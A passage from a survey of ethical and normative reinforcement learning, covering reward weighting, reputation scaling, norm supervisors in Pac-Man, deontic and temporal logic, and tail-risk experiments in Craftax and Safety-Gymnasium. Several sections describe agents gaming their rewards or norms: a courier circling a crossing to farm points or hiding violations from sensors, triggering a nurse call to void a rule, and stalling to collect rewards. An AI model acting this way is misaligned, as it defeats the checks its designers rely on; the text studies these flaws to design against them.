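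Suitable positive weights provably exist for any strict ranking of values in a finite MOMDP. The proof starts with the two lowest-ranked values and finds a weight that gives the higher one priority. It then treats their weighted sum as a single objective, finds a weight for the next value up, and continues to the top. To calculate the weights, the algorithm finds the convex hull, picks the best policy under the ranking, and solves a linear program for small weights that put this policy ahead of all the others by a set margin.

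In the test, a car has to reach its destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumpy ground. Safety ranks first, comfort second and achievement third. The car gets 14 for arriving and −1 at every other step, and loses 10 for each collision or bumpy area. If it optimizes only for its own task, it scores 10 on achievement but −20 and −7.5 on the other two values. A Q-learning agent learned the ethical policy, which scores 6 on achievement and incurs no penalties.

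The calculated weights were 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. Safety had the smallest weight even though it was the most important value, because the weights only have to keep the agent from gaining reward through violations on this particular map. Anyone who read the weights as priorities would get the order backwards.

The example doesn't really test the ranking of safety above comfort, since one policy is perfect on both. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the work, reports that the car behaves differently when the order of the values changes.

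Computing time rises steeply with the number of values. In the 2023 paper's tests on artificial grids with seven positions per dimension and one dimension per value, four values took about 6 seconds, five took 49 seconds, six took 12 minutes and seven took 4.8 hours. Nearly all of that time went into finding the convex hull. If a user reorders the values, the algorithm can reuse the hull and recalculate the weights in a fraction of a second.

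### Many agents and approximate learning

When several agents learn together, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) adapts the embedding to this case. The target is now an equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. The guarantee requires strong assumptions, including that every agent can observe the whole environment.

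*Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) gives up the guarantee so that it can use neural networks on larger problems. The method first trains the agents with a very large ethical weight to get a reference policy, then trains them again with a weight of zero. For each agent, it calculates the weight at which the two policies would score the same. It takes the largest of these weights, adds a small margin and trains the agents once more. If they don't match the reference policy, the procedure repeats with a higher weight.

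They tested this in a game where five agents collect apples on a 16 × 32 grid and need 15 each to survive. Two of the agents are efficient gatherers, while the other three often fail to pick up an apple. Agents with a surplus can put apples in a donation box, from which others can take them. Donating a surplus apple earns 0.7 ethical points, and taking one without justification costs 1 point. The results for one of the efficient agents, and for the group, were:

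| Ethical weight | Agent's individual total | Agent's ethical total | Games in which all five survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −125.33 | −0.28 | 0% |
| 10 | −164.65 | 15.33 | 100% |
| 2.6 | −138.02 | 15.95 | 100% |

The weight of 2.6 comes from this agent's first two rows. When the weight rises from 0 to 10, the agent loses about 39 individual points and gains about 15.6 ethical points, so the two policies tie at a weight of about 2.5. With the final weight, the agents took no unethical actions in 1,000 games of 500 steps each.

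The table also shows that the agent donated about as much at a weight of 2.6 as at 10 but lost less of its own reward, which is a reason not to use an excessively large weight. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues add that large ethical rewards can be costly to provide and can destabilise training, so that agents ignore their own tasks. These are good reasons to avoid a weight of 10, but they don't show that the weight should be as close as possible to the threshold. An approximate learner needs some margin, and the researchers could confirm that 2.6 was enough only by testing it. Another training run might also end in a different equilibrium, since their definition of an ethical game requires only one equilibrium to be ethical.

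### Learning the ethical reward from people

The methods above take the ethical rewards as given, but ethics shaping, which Yueh-Hua Wu and Shou-De Lin proposed in 2017, derives them from human data. It assumes that most people behave ethically most of the time. A model estimates how likely people are to take each action in each state, and the agent then receives extra rewards for common actions and penalties for rare ones. If nearly everyone in the hospital slows down near patients, the courier learns to do so even though nobody wrote the norm down. But it also learns to prop open a fire door if most of the staff do, because the method doesn't distinguish widespread bad habits from norms.

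In 2021 Md Sultan Al Nahian and colleagues used stories instead of recorded behaviour. Their "normative prior" was a language model trained on *Goofus and Gallant*, a children's comic about a badly behaved boy and a well-behaved one. The model classified descriptions of behaviour as normative or not, and its classifications provided a second reward for agents playing text-based games. The researchers combined this with the task reward through policy shaping, in which outside feedback adjusts the probabilities of actions. The agents could still complete their tasks, and people judged their behaviour to be more normative. Such a classifier can score situations that its designers never listed, but its scores may be wrong.

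### HAVA: pay that depends on the agent's record

Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, use both written rules and norms learned from data. Legal and safety rules are mandatory, so if the agent picks a forbidden action, the system carries out the nearest permitted one instead. Social norms come from human data, and the agent may break them at a cost. The method doesn't add an ethical reward. It scales the task reward by the agent's reputation, a number $c$ between 0 and 1 that records how well the agent has complied:

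$$R = \begin{cases} c\,r & \text{if } r \geq 0 \\ (2 - c)\,r & \text{if } r < 0 \end{cases}$$

With a reputation of 0.5, a parcel worth 1 point earns the courier only 0.5, and a penalty of 1 becomes 1.5. A violation lowers the reputation at once, and good behaviour restores it gradually:

$$c_{t+1} = \min\left(c_t + \alpha\left(e^{c_t} - 1\right) + 0.001,\; \delta_t\right)$$

Here $\delta_t$ measures how well the latest action complied, from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the system recovers after a violation. Recovery from a serious violation takes 4 steps with $\alpha = 10$ and 10 steps with $\alpha = 1$.

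Varys and colleagues illustrate the effect on a grid where the agent earns 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every other step. A social norm forbids walking on the lawn. They calculated the value of three routes:

| Steps to regain full reputation | Worst violation | Lesser violation | Around the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

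The agent prefers the worst route if it can recover in 4 steps, the lesser violation if it needs 5 to 8, and the route around the lawn if it needs 9 or more. So the right $\alpha$ depends on the environment, as the ethical weight does, and a setting that works on one map may fail on another with a longer walk after the lawn. The penalty for a violation also depends on when it happens. An agent that recovers before it reaches the goal still collects the full reward of 100, so a courier could rush past patients early in its journey and behave perfectly just before it hands over the parcels.

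In a simulated road junction, an agent that needed 15 steps to recover its reputation broke social norms more often than one that needed 45. Varys and colleagues also found that agents with only the written rules behaved unsocially, while agents with only the learned norms might break safety rules given the chance. This supports separating the two kinds of norm. In the earlier placement table's terms, HAVA is an action filter for the mandatory rules and a reward method for the social ones. Its policy takes the agent's reputation as an input, so the system that monitors compliance has to keep running after training.

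### Value-admissible behaviour

An agent can achieve a good total or average despite doing something unacceptable along the way. To address this, Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation*, define value-admissible behaviour as behaviour that meets conditions on the whole sequence of states. In their example, a tanker distributes water to four villages during a drought. The value is equity, measured as 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality.

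The strictest condition, local behaviour, requires the tanker to choose the action with the fairest immediate result at every step. A relaxed version accepts any action whose result is within $\epsilon$ of the fairest, which may allow a much better average later. Another condition requires equity to stay above a floor $\tau$ in every state. Suppose one plan keeps equity at 0.7 throughout, and another alternates between 1.0 and 0.4. Both average 0.7, but only the first satisfies this condition when $\tau = 0.5$.

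Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues object that ethical environments can't express a condition on a sequence if no reward can capture it. The floor is a borderline case, because a designer could penalise every state below it. But the tanker's task has no fixed end, and the researchers maximise its average reward per step. Over an endless run, a single day of severe shortage doesn't change that average, however large the penalty's weight. They therefore combine the relaxed local condition with methods from constrained reinforcement learning, which are meant to keep the tanker out of states below the floor.

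### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee of an ethical environment depends on the quality of its ethical rewards. If the hospital forgets to penalise its courier robot for blocking wheelchairs, the robot may block them and still be ethical-optimal. One response is to give the people affected more control over the rewards and trade-offs. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, drop the fixed ranking of values. They compute a Pareto front of protocols, which are rules for what to do in each situation, and let an organisation such as a fire department choose one. Another response is to replace the list of rewards with explicit reasoning. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes AJAR, a system that uses argumentation theory to judge an agent's actions against moral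 values. Methods that learn values from groups of people shift control over the rewards and trade-offs to whoever chooses the groups and the questions.

Even when rewards are sensible, an agent may exploit flaws in how those rewards measure behaviour, which researchers call reward hacking. If the courier earns a caution point for every slow crossing, it can collect points by going back and forth over the same crossing. A large ethical weight makes this worse because it multiplies the reward for the trick. Punishments are less open to this kind of exploitation because an agent can't get more than zero from them, though it may still learn to hide violations from the sensors. Careful design can also remove some loopholes. In the apple game, an agent with plenty of apples that donates one and takes it back gains 0.7 and loses 1, for a net loss of 0.3 each time.

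Even when every reward is accurate, praise can compensate for breaking a norm. Ethical embedding defines separate rewards for norms and praise, then adds them with equal weight. If the courier can guide two visitors for 10 points each by breaking one norm with a penalty of 10, its ethical total rises from 0 to 10. The proof rules this out only by assuming that some policy achieves the maximum on both. If no policy does, a designer can use the ranked version and put the norm above the praise. Ghasemi and Crowley suggest keeping a separate reward for each virtue and selecting only policies that meet a minimum on every one.

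Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, objects that moral rewards tend to presuppose consequentialism, because they judge actions purely by their outcomes. The normative reward is a partial exception, since it can punish an act regardless of its outcome. But the agent still minimises the total punishment, so it would break a norm once today to avoid breaking it twice tomorrow, which someone who believes in strict duties would refuse to do.

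Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish a right action from a fitting response to the reasons for it, so a person who donates to charity only to look good does the right thing without responding fittingly. A courier robot that slows down because it gets a reward for doing so is in a similar position. This may not matter to a patient in the corridor, as long as the robot slows down. It matters more when someone asks the robot to justify its behaviour, or when it meets a situation that its rewards don't cover.

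Dargasz instead proposes an agent that learns which facts are reasons for which obligations. In her example, a delivery robot crosses a narrow bridge where people sometimes fall into the water. A person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge is a reason not to push past. If the robot ignores a drowning person, a human judge tells it which reason it missed, and the robot adds a rule. Dargasz compared a prototype with an agent trained in an ethical environment and found the results promising, though they also revealed limitations in the design.

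## How do norm-based methods constrain an agent?

A norm is a rule about what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted in given circumstances. For example, Dargasz's delivery robot learns that it must attempt a rescue if somebody is in the water. A numerical limit, such as at most 6 missed caution points per shift, only sets how much of something is acceptable. Norms also have conditions and exceptions. Designers can rank norms in case they conflict, and can add duties that apply when an agent has already broken one.

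### Four rules for the courier

Suppose the hospital gives its courier robot these rules:

- It must not pass within a metre of a patient.
- It may do so if a nurse calls it to the bedside.
- It must deliver emergency medicine within ten minutes, and this takes priority over keeping its distance.
- If it wrongly passes within a metre of a patient, it must slow to a crawl.

The list contains a prohibition, a permission that makes an exception to it, and an obligation that can conflict with it. The duty to slow down is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises only when the agent breaks another norm. A limit of zero close passes can't express this duty, because every route that breaks the limit is equally unacceptable, and a robot caught in a narrow corridor therefore has no reason to slow down. Two penalties can express it. If the robot loses 10 points for passing close and another 5 for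 doing so at speed, it loses 10 points for a slow pass and 15 for a fast one.

Deontic logic writes "p is obligatory" as $O(p)$ and defines prohibition and permission from it:

$$F(p) \equiv O(\neg p), \qquad P(p) \equiv \neg O(\neg p)$$

In deontic logic, $p$ is forbidden if not-$p$ is obligatory, and permitted if not-$p$ isn't obligatory. New information often cancels a conclusion about what an agent must do, which can't happen in ordinary logic. For example, the courier has to keep its distance only until the nurse calls. Defeasible deontic logic allows for this by letting exceptions and higher-ranked rules override a conclusion.

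An agent also needs rules that connect the words in a norm to what it can detect and do. Philosophers call these constitutive norms, and they have the form "X counts as Y". For the courier, driving through the curtain of an occupied bed might count as passing within a metre of a patient.

### A supervisor that filters actions

The normative supervisor of Neufeld and colleagues is a program that sits between an agent's sensors and its policy. In vegan Pac-Man, its norm base contains the rule that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. Pac-Man can only stop or move in one of four directions, and can eat a ghost only while the ghost is "scared", which happens for a short time after Pac-Man eats a power pellet. At each step, the supervisor works as follows:

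1. It translates the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into logical facts.
2. It adds the constitutive norms for that situation. Moving north, for example, counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost could reach the cell to the north.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out which moves are forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes those moves, and the policy picks the remaining one with the highest expected score.

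If every move is forbidden, the supervisor looks for the least bad one. It assumes in turn that each move is obligatory, then scores the move by subtracting the number of rules the assumption overrides from the number that still apply. It selects the move with the highest score, and the policy breaks any ties. The score counts rules without weighing harm, so a courier might hit a patient to avoid breaking two trivial rules.

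Neufeld and colleagues trained a "hungry" policy to chase scared ghosts for points, then ran it for 1,000 games under each set of norms. In the vegetarian version, the blue ghost is the only one the agent must not eat.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
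| Vegan, and no power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |

The vegan norm cut the number of ghosts eaten by about 98%, and Pac-Man won only slightly fewer games. But the test isn't very demanding, because a policy that had never learned to tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones avoided both kinds and ate only 0.067 ghosts per game without a supervisor.

The remaining violations happened when Pac-Man was trapped. Neufeld and colleagues proved that Pac-Man has no permitted move only when it is between two scared ghosts in a corridor or in a dead end with one approaching. The supervisor looks only one step ahead, so it can't steer Pac-Man away from these places, but designers can find them in its log and add rules against entering them. The log of an early vegetarian test also contained a case the norms didn't cover. Pac-Man and the blue ghost had stepped onto a power pellet together, and the ghost became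 scared only after Pac-Man had committed to the move.

A policy can fail when it has never trained with the supervisor that filters its moves, as the test without power pellets shows. Pac-Man didn't need those pellets to win, but its policy kept choosing moves toward them. When the supervisor blocked those moves, the second-best move was sometimes to stop, and Pac-Man stood still until a ghost ate it.

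Neufeld and colleagues also tested an exception that let Pac-Man eat ghosts freely after a first violation. With this exception, Pac-Man broke the norm in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. The vegan agent without the exception ate 43 ghosts in its 1,000 games. They attribute the extra violations to the points Pac-Man collected from ghosts it was allowed to eat, which drew it into more traps, but the difference between 43 and 55 could easily be chance. They also tested a contrary-to-duty obligation, which required Pac-Man to stand still if it ate a ghost. In a recorded situation with no permitted move, the supervisor then recommended only stopping.

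Designers can also replace the supervisor's reasoning program. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) switched to one called DLV and tested the new supervisor on the same vegan and vegetarian games.

### Switching between two policies

In policy orchestration, Noothigattu and colleagues combined a score-seeking policy with a norm-abiding one. They inferred a reward for the norm-abiding policy from 100 demonstrations by a program that moved randomly 3% of the time to imitate human error.

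A contextual bandit decides which policy makes each move. This is an algorithm that picks one of a few options according to the situation and learns from the results. After each move, it receives

$$\lambda\left(r^C + \gamma V^C(s')\right) + (1-\lambda)\left(r^R + \gamma V^R(s')\right)$$

where $r^C$ is the learned reward for norm-abiding play, $r^R$ is the game's reward, and $V^C$ and $V^R$ are the values of the next state $s'$ under the two policies. The designer sets $\lambda$. At 0 the score-seeking policy always plays, and at 1 the norm-abiding one does.

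For moderate values of $\lambda$, the bandit learned to use the score-seeking policy while no ghost was scared and to switch to the norm-abiding one as soon as a ghost was. A courier could similarly hurry through empty corridors and switch to its careful policy near patients. However, apart from a constant, the bandit's only input was the distance to the nearest scared ghost, which is what matters for this norm. It might not have learned when to switch if its input had been less suited to the norm.

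Pac-Man ate many ghosts when $\lambda$ was 0.215 or below, and almost none when it was above 0.22. The courier's behavior also changes abruptly, at a weight of 0.5.

The method is hard to classify, partly because it mixes inverse and multi-objective learning and partly because it behaves above the tipping point as if it had a constraint, although a large enough reward could still outweigh the norm. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that they could have combined the objectives earlier, by adding the two rewards or by mixing norm-abiding demonstrations with score-seeking ones. Adding the rewards would have made it an ordinary weighted-sum method, and mixing the demonstrations would have made it plain inverse reinforcement learning. They combined policies instead so that an observer can see which policy is in control at any moment.

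Neufeld and colleagues object that this doesn't justify the agent's choices and may not stay transparent with more complex norms. Their numerical comparison is less useful. They compare their results with an average of 0.03 ghosts and a score of about 1,269, but Noothigattu and colleagues report those figures for the norm-abiding policy alone, without the bandit.

### What temporal logic can express

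Safe reinforcement learning already includes methods for training an agent to satisfy a logical formula, or for building a shield that enforces one. The formulas are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of states with operators such as $G$ for "always" and $X$ for "in the next state". Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni ask in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* whether these methods can also handle norms.

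No formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) can represent an obligation itself. Suppose a formula meant "p is obligatory" and was true of exactly the sequences that comply. Its negation would then mean "p isn't obligatory", which is a permission. Nothing can violate a permission, so the negation would be true of every sequence. Any sequence that complies with the obligation would then make both the formula and its negation true, which is a contradiction.

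LTL can still describe behaviour that contains no violations. If $p$ is obligatory whenever $q$ is true, the compliant sequences are those that satisfy

$$G(q \rightarrow p)$$

Neufeld and colleagues give an algorithm that turns a whole set of norms into a formula. It goes through every combination of facts, uses the deontic reasoner to find the ones that involve a violation, and excludes them in the formula. Designers can build exceptions into the conditions. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of facts, but the algorithm only has to run once, before training.

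The translation is less reliable for norms about actions, because the formulas refer only to states. The algorithm must represent an action by the states before and after it, and different actions can lead to the same state. In one test, a merchant crossing a forest is forbidden to cut down a second tree. The formula represents cutting as moving from a state with a tree to a state with wood, so it would also forbid walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood already lies.

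Contrary-to-duty obligations cause a deeper problem. A common example in philosophy is "gentle murder", in which you must not kill, but if you do, you must kill gently. A formula that requires full compliance rules out killing, so the duty to be gentle never matters. If the formula also accepts gentle killing, it gives the agent no reason to avoid killing.

A second test with the merchant had the same structure. The merchant must avoid dangerous areas, but if it enters one, it must hand over its goods to the bandits there. Under the full-compliance formula, the merchant couldn't leave home because the only way out was dangerous. Under the weaker formula, its best route went through both dangerous areas, even though one was avoidable. An agent with the normative supervisor behaved as intended. The researchers worked out the routes for the two formulas by hand because their shielding software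 wasn't ready, so the test illustrates the logic rather than the performance of a trained agent.

### Penalties for broken norms

A designer can avoid this dilemma by giving each norm its own reward or penalty instead of requiring one formula to hold. An earlier technique, the restraining bolt, rewards an agent whenever its behaviour satisfies a formula. This can backfire with conditional norms. For example, a rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing is satisfied whenever there are no pedestrians. An agent rewarded each time may delay finishing its journey to collect more rewards, which Neufeld and Agata Ciabattoni call procrastination. Similarly, a courier rewarded for every step at a safe distance from patients could stay in an empty storeroom instead of making deliveries.

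To avoid this, the normative restraining bolt, introduced by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, punishes violations instead. A typical violation formula is "at some point $q$ is true and $p$ isn't". A small automaton tracks the agent's progress towards a violation and triggers the penalty if one occurs. For the emergency medicine, the automaton would record whether the ten minutes have started and whether the delivery has happened. A later version treats norms as ranked objectives. In its test, the merchant also had a deadline for reaching the market, which took priority over avoiding danger. The merchant entered one dangerous area because it had no other way to meet the deadline, but avoided the next even though going through would have earned it more.

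Calculating penalties that guarantee such a ranking took up to 256 GB of memory for two norms in a small grid. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) search for penalties by trial instead. They train agents with 100 settings and pick the one with the best combination of game score and compliance, weighting each rank of norm ten times as heavily as the one below. This gives up the guarantee but avoids producing an agent that sacrifices everything else for a tiny improvement on its top norm.

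They tested the method on a smaller Pac-Man maze with two learning algorithms, PPO and a neural-network version of Q-learning called DQN. Without norms, the agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. With a penalty for eating ghosts, they ate fewer than 0.01 per game and still won 89% to 93% of their games. The supervised agents in the older experiments ate more, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the mazes and the amount of training were so different.

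A harder set of norms also required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, and ranked this duty above the ban on eating ghosts. The ideal agent would therefore eat exactly one. The PPO agents ate 1.03 ghosts on average and missed the deadline in about 4% of games. The DQN agents missed it in 41% of games and won only 18%. When a further duty required Pac-Man to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost, the PPO agents violated it only about three times per 1,000 games. Numerical penalties can therefore produce quite subtle normative behaviour, but how well they work depends heavily on the learning algorithm.

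### Learning reasons and weighing arguments

The methods that use explicit norms need someone to write the norms down. Dargasz's robot instead learns its norms from its judge as default rules. Each rule derives an obligation from a fact, unless a stronger rule overrides it. The judge can also teach the robot which rule is stronger. On the bridge, the robot might learn that rescuing a drowning person takes priority over not pushing someone out of the way.

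Separate components then carry out the obligations. A shield can enforce the ban on pushing people, since it only has to block certain moves. It can't carry out a rescue, which takes a series of moves, so Dargasz trains a neural network for that. Most of the other methods were tested mainly on prohibitions, and this division makes it easier to include duties to help. Dargasz tested the design on simulated bridges, including a larger one and some with random events, using a program as the judge. The design doesn't account for consequences and their probabilities, a weakness Dargasz discusses. A robot that ranks rescue first might push a bystander into the river even if the rescue was almost certain to fail.

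Benoît Alcaraz's thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, addresses disagreements among stakeholders over whether a norm applies. The learning agent is Pinocchio, and a set of advisers acts as Jiminy Cricket, his conscience. The advisers represent stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, and each contributes arguments, some of which attack others. For the courier, "a nurse has called" attacks "a patient is near, so keep your distance", and "the patient is infectious" attacks the nurse's argument. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if other accepted arguments defeat its attackers. Here nothing attacks the infection argument, so it defeats the nurse's argument and the rule about distance applies again.

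The system, π-NoCCHIO, uses the outcome to decide whether the agent has violated a norm, and the agent learns to prioritize avoiding violations over its ordinary reward. Alcaraz tested it on four versions of a grid game in which a taxi must respect norms such as not speeding. Writing all the arguments by hand would take a lot of work, so the thesis also presents an algorithm that extracts them from data.

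Exceptions allow what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which an agent arranges for a norm not to apply. If the courier may approach patients when a nurse calls, it could learn to trigger the call button itself. This would break no rule, so it wouldn't appear in a log of violations. Alcaraz tests countermeasures in settings that differ in whether the agent or an outside event cancels the norm, and in whether a fully compliant route exists. Any method that allows exceptions, not just argumentation, gives the agent an incentive to bring them about.

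### What remains without the filter

The methods differ most clearly in what happens when someone removes the part that enforces the norms. The guarantees in this table assume that the norms are correct and that the agent detects the relevant facts.

| Method | Guarantee | Behaviour after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Filter at run time | No violation at this step if a compliant action exists | The original policy takes over, and Pac-Man eats 1.74 ghosts per game instead of 0.043 |
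| Logical constraint in training | The highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula, if training finds the best policy | A fixed policy keeps complying, unless it relied on a shield during training |
| Penalty in the reward | The best policy for the chosen penalties, if training finds it | A fixed policy keeps complying, but further training without the penalty can undo this |

An agent trained with penalties sometimes still needs its automata, because its network takes the state of each one as an input. Without that input, the courier couldn't track whether it still had an urgent delivery to make. The same is true of agents whose logical constraints depend on past events.

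When norms change, agents trained with constraints or penalties usually have to learn again, unlike agents with a filter. However, the ranked version of the penalty method lets designers switch individual norms off and on.

Designers can also combine training with filtering. Neufeld used the supervisor to assign punishments during training, then tested the trained agents with and without it. Training can compensate for the filter's inability to account for later consequences, and the filter can block dangerous moves that the agent still attempts after training. If the filter also logs every move it blocks, the hospital can see how much the robot depends on it before deciding whether to switch the filter off.

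## Which family keeps best to ethical limits in experiments?

Which family does best depends on the limit. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simple penalty worked about as well as any other method when the agent had to avoid any violation. When the agent was allowed at most one violation per episode, a non-linear utility function applied to each episode worked best. Few other experiments compare several families on the same task, and their results don't all agree.

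### Three dilemmas in a survival game

Singh and colleagues used Craftax, a video game in which an agent explores randomly generated levels, gathers resources and tries to survive. They defined three rules that an agent should be able to profit from breaking:

- **No Killing:** the agent must not kill harmless creatures such as cows, which are easy food. It can grow plants instead.
- **Sustainability:** the agent may harvest 8 units of wood per episode, and every further unit is a violation.
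- **Proportional Force:** the agent must not kill a hostile creature that is more than five tiles away.

They compared four ways of training. The first subtracts 10 points from the game score for each violation, and some versions also end the episode after the first or the fourth. The second multiplies that penalty by one of five weights between 0.1 and 10. The third is the adaptive Lagrangian, with a limit on the average number of violations. The fourth applies a smoothed thresholded ordering to each episode's totals, following the ESR criterion:

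$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - c\,v$$

Here $R$ is the episode's game score, $v$ the number of violations, $k$ the number allowed and $c$ a small penalty for each violation. The function $\sigma$ is close to 1 when its input is well above zero and close to 0 when its input is well below zero. With $k = 1$ and $c = 1$, an episode with a game score of 35 is worth about 34 after one violation and about −2 after two.

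Singh and colleagues trained every agent with the same version of PPO for a billion steps. They used three random seeds per setting, for a total of 183 training runs. They then tested all the agents without penalties or forced endings and used a single program to count every violation. The game records only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode, so its records would have missed repeated kills.

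The per-episode agents also receive their running totals as an input, which might have given them an unfair advantage. To control for this, Singh and colleagues gave the same input to agents trained on a weighted sum. In other controls, they tested the effects of discounting and of learning the utility function from ranked episodes instead of writing it down.

### The same averages but different worst episodes

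An agent with no ethical penalty scored 37.1 on average and killed a harmless creature in 95% of No Killing episodes. Agents that almost never killed scored about 31 or 32, whichever method trained them. On a graph of average score against average violations, the four methods lay along the same curve.

The differences appeared when Singh and colleagues picked agents with similar average scores and looked at single episodes, about 2,400 for each method:

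| Method | Average score | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode utility, one kill allowed | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The last column shows conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average number of kills in the worst 10% of episodes. The per-episode agent killed two creatures in 0.4% of episodes and never killed three. Its worst 10% therefore consists of the 0.4% of all episodes with two kills and another 9.6% with one, for an average of 1.04.

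Averages can't show this difference because they don't reflect how violations are spread across episodes. Suppose one courier robot passes too close to a patient once on each of ten shifts, while another does so ten times on one shift and never on the other nine. Both average one violation per shift, but in the worst tenth of shifts the first robot averages one violation and the second averages ten.

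The methods also share a curve for a mathematical reason. The average score and the average number of violations depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state. Weighted sums, with mixtures of policies where necessary, can reach the best combinations of the two. A per-episode method can't improve on those combinations, but it can spread the same number of violations differently across episodes.

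Receiving running totals as extra input doesn't explain the result. A weighted-sum agent that received its totals scored 32.5 and averaged 1.12 kills in its worst tenth, compared with 1.18 for an ordinary weighted-sum agent that scored 32.9.

### How large is the advantage?

The table makes the weighted sum look worse than it is. Its agent has the highest score of the three, and on the same trade-off curve a higher score comes with more violations. This agent's average violation rate was nearly twice that of the other two. Singh and colleagues say the higher score makes the comparison favour the weighted sum, but it is fairer to use the weighted-sum agent that scored 32.9. The per-episode agent still did better than that agent on both measures, but the gap in the worst tenth was 0.14 kills instead of 1.16.

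The Lagrangian agent had almost the same score and average violation rate as the per-episode agent, so this comparison is less confounded. The figures of 0.4% and 1.3% correspond to about 10 and 31 episodes. The difference is statistically significant, but a designer might reasonably choose the simpler method.

With a limit of zero, the advantage nearly disappears, because an average close to zero allows few bad episodes. The agent trained with a plain penalty killed in about 1% of episodes and scored 31.8, while the strict per-episode agent killed in almost none and scored 30.9.

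When the limit was loosened to one, two and four kills, agents scored 34.2, 34.0 and 33.2 respectively. Singh and colleagues infer that most of the temptation lies in the first kill. However, the weighted-sum agent scored 35.3 and rarely killed more than two creatures. Its utility would be about 34.4 under the function for four kills, higher than that of the agent trained on that function, so the training must have missed a better policy. Discounting may partly explain this, since the control without it showed that discounting lowered the score by about 3 points in No Killing.

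The other two dilemmas provide less evidence. In Sustainability, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations for the per-episode method and 3.73 for the Lagrangian. But the reward for extra wood barely exceeded the penalty for taking it, so the agents had little reason to use their allowance, and one training run collapsed. The per-episode agents exceeded one violation in 10% of episodes. In any single run with that rate, the worst tenth would average at least 2 violations, not 1.14, so the three runs presumably behaved very differently.

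Proportional Force turned out not to be a dilemma, since even the agent without an ethical penalty broke the rule only about once in 70,000 steps. At high game scores, the learned utility function wrongly ranked three violations above one, because its training examples contained no episode with more than one violation.

### When no method controls the worst episodes

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the worst tenth of episodes in Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. The costs concern safety rather than ethics, but several of the methods are the same. In the navigation tasks, a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. In the locomotion tasks, it must move without exceeding a speed limit. Each episode has a cost limit of 25.

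In one navigation task, constrained policy optimisation kept the average cost within the limit, at 19, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It scored only 2.9 points, while three other constrained methods scored about 25 but exceeded the limit even on average. Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger approaches in 38 training runs. One added the remaining cost budget to the state, as Sauté RL does, and another adjusted the penalty according to the worst episodes. As the penalties grew, the robots stopped doing their task, yet their worst episodes still had costs at least five times the limit.

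In the locomotion tasks, several methods, including one that penalised only the average predicted cost, kept the worst tenth within the limit and still performed well. The task therefore seemed to matter more than the method. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can control its worst episodes when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. Their own method kept every episode of one running task within the limit, but was both safe and successful in only 7% of episodes in a button-pressing task. They caution that the link is only a correlation, since all the successes came from locomotion and all the failures from navigation.

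No Killing may be an easy case by this standard, because the agent can farm instead of hunting. A courier that has to cross a crowded ward on every route might exceed a per-episode limit no matter how its designers trained it.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) separately measures how often an agent breaks a limit, as the share of episodes over it, and how badly, as the average excess in those episodes. In No Killing, the weighted-sum agent went over a limit of one kill in 13.8% of episodes, but by only about 1.1 kills on average, so its problem was mainly how often it broke the limit. The ADRC paper also counts violations during training, which the Craftax results leave out because they cover only fully trained agents.

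### Ranked norms in trolley problems

Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, offer a test for agents that have to follow several norms in order of priority. It consists of 98 grid-world problems based on the trolley problem. A "morality chain" ranks the norms, and each norm $i$ gets a score $M_i$ between 0 and 1, averaged over episodes. The overall score is a weighted average:

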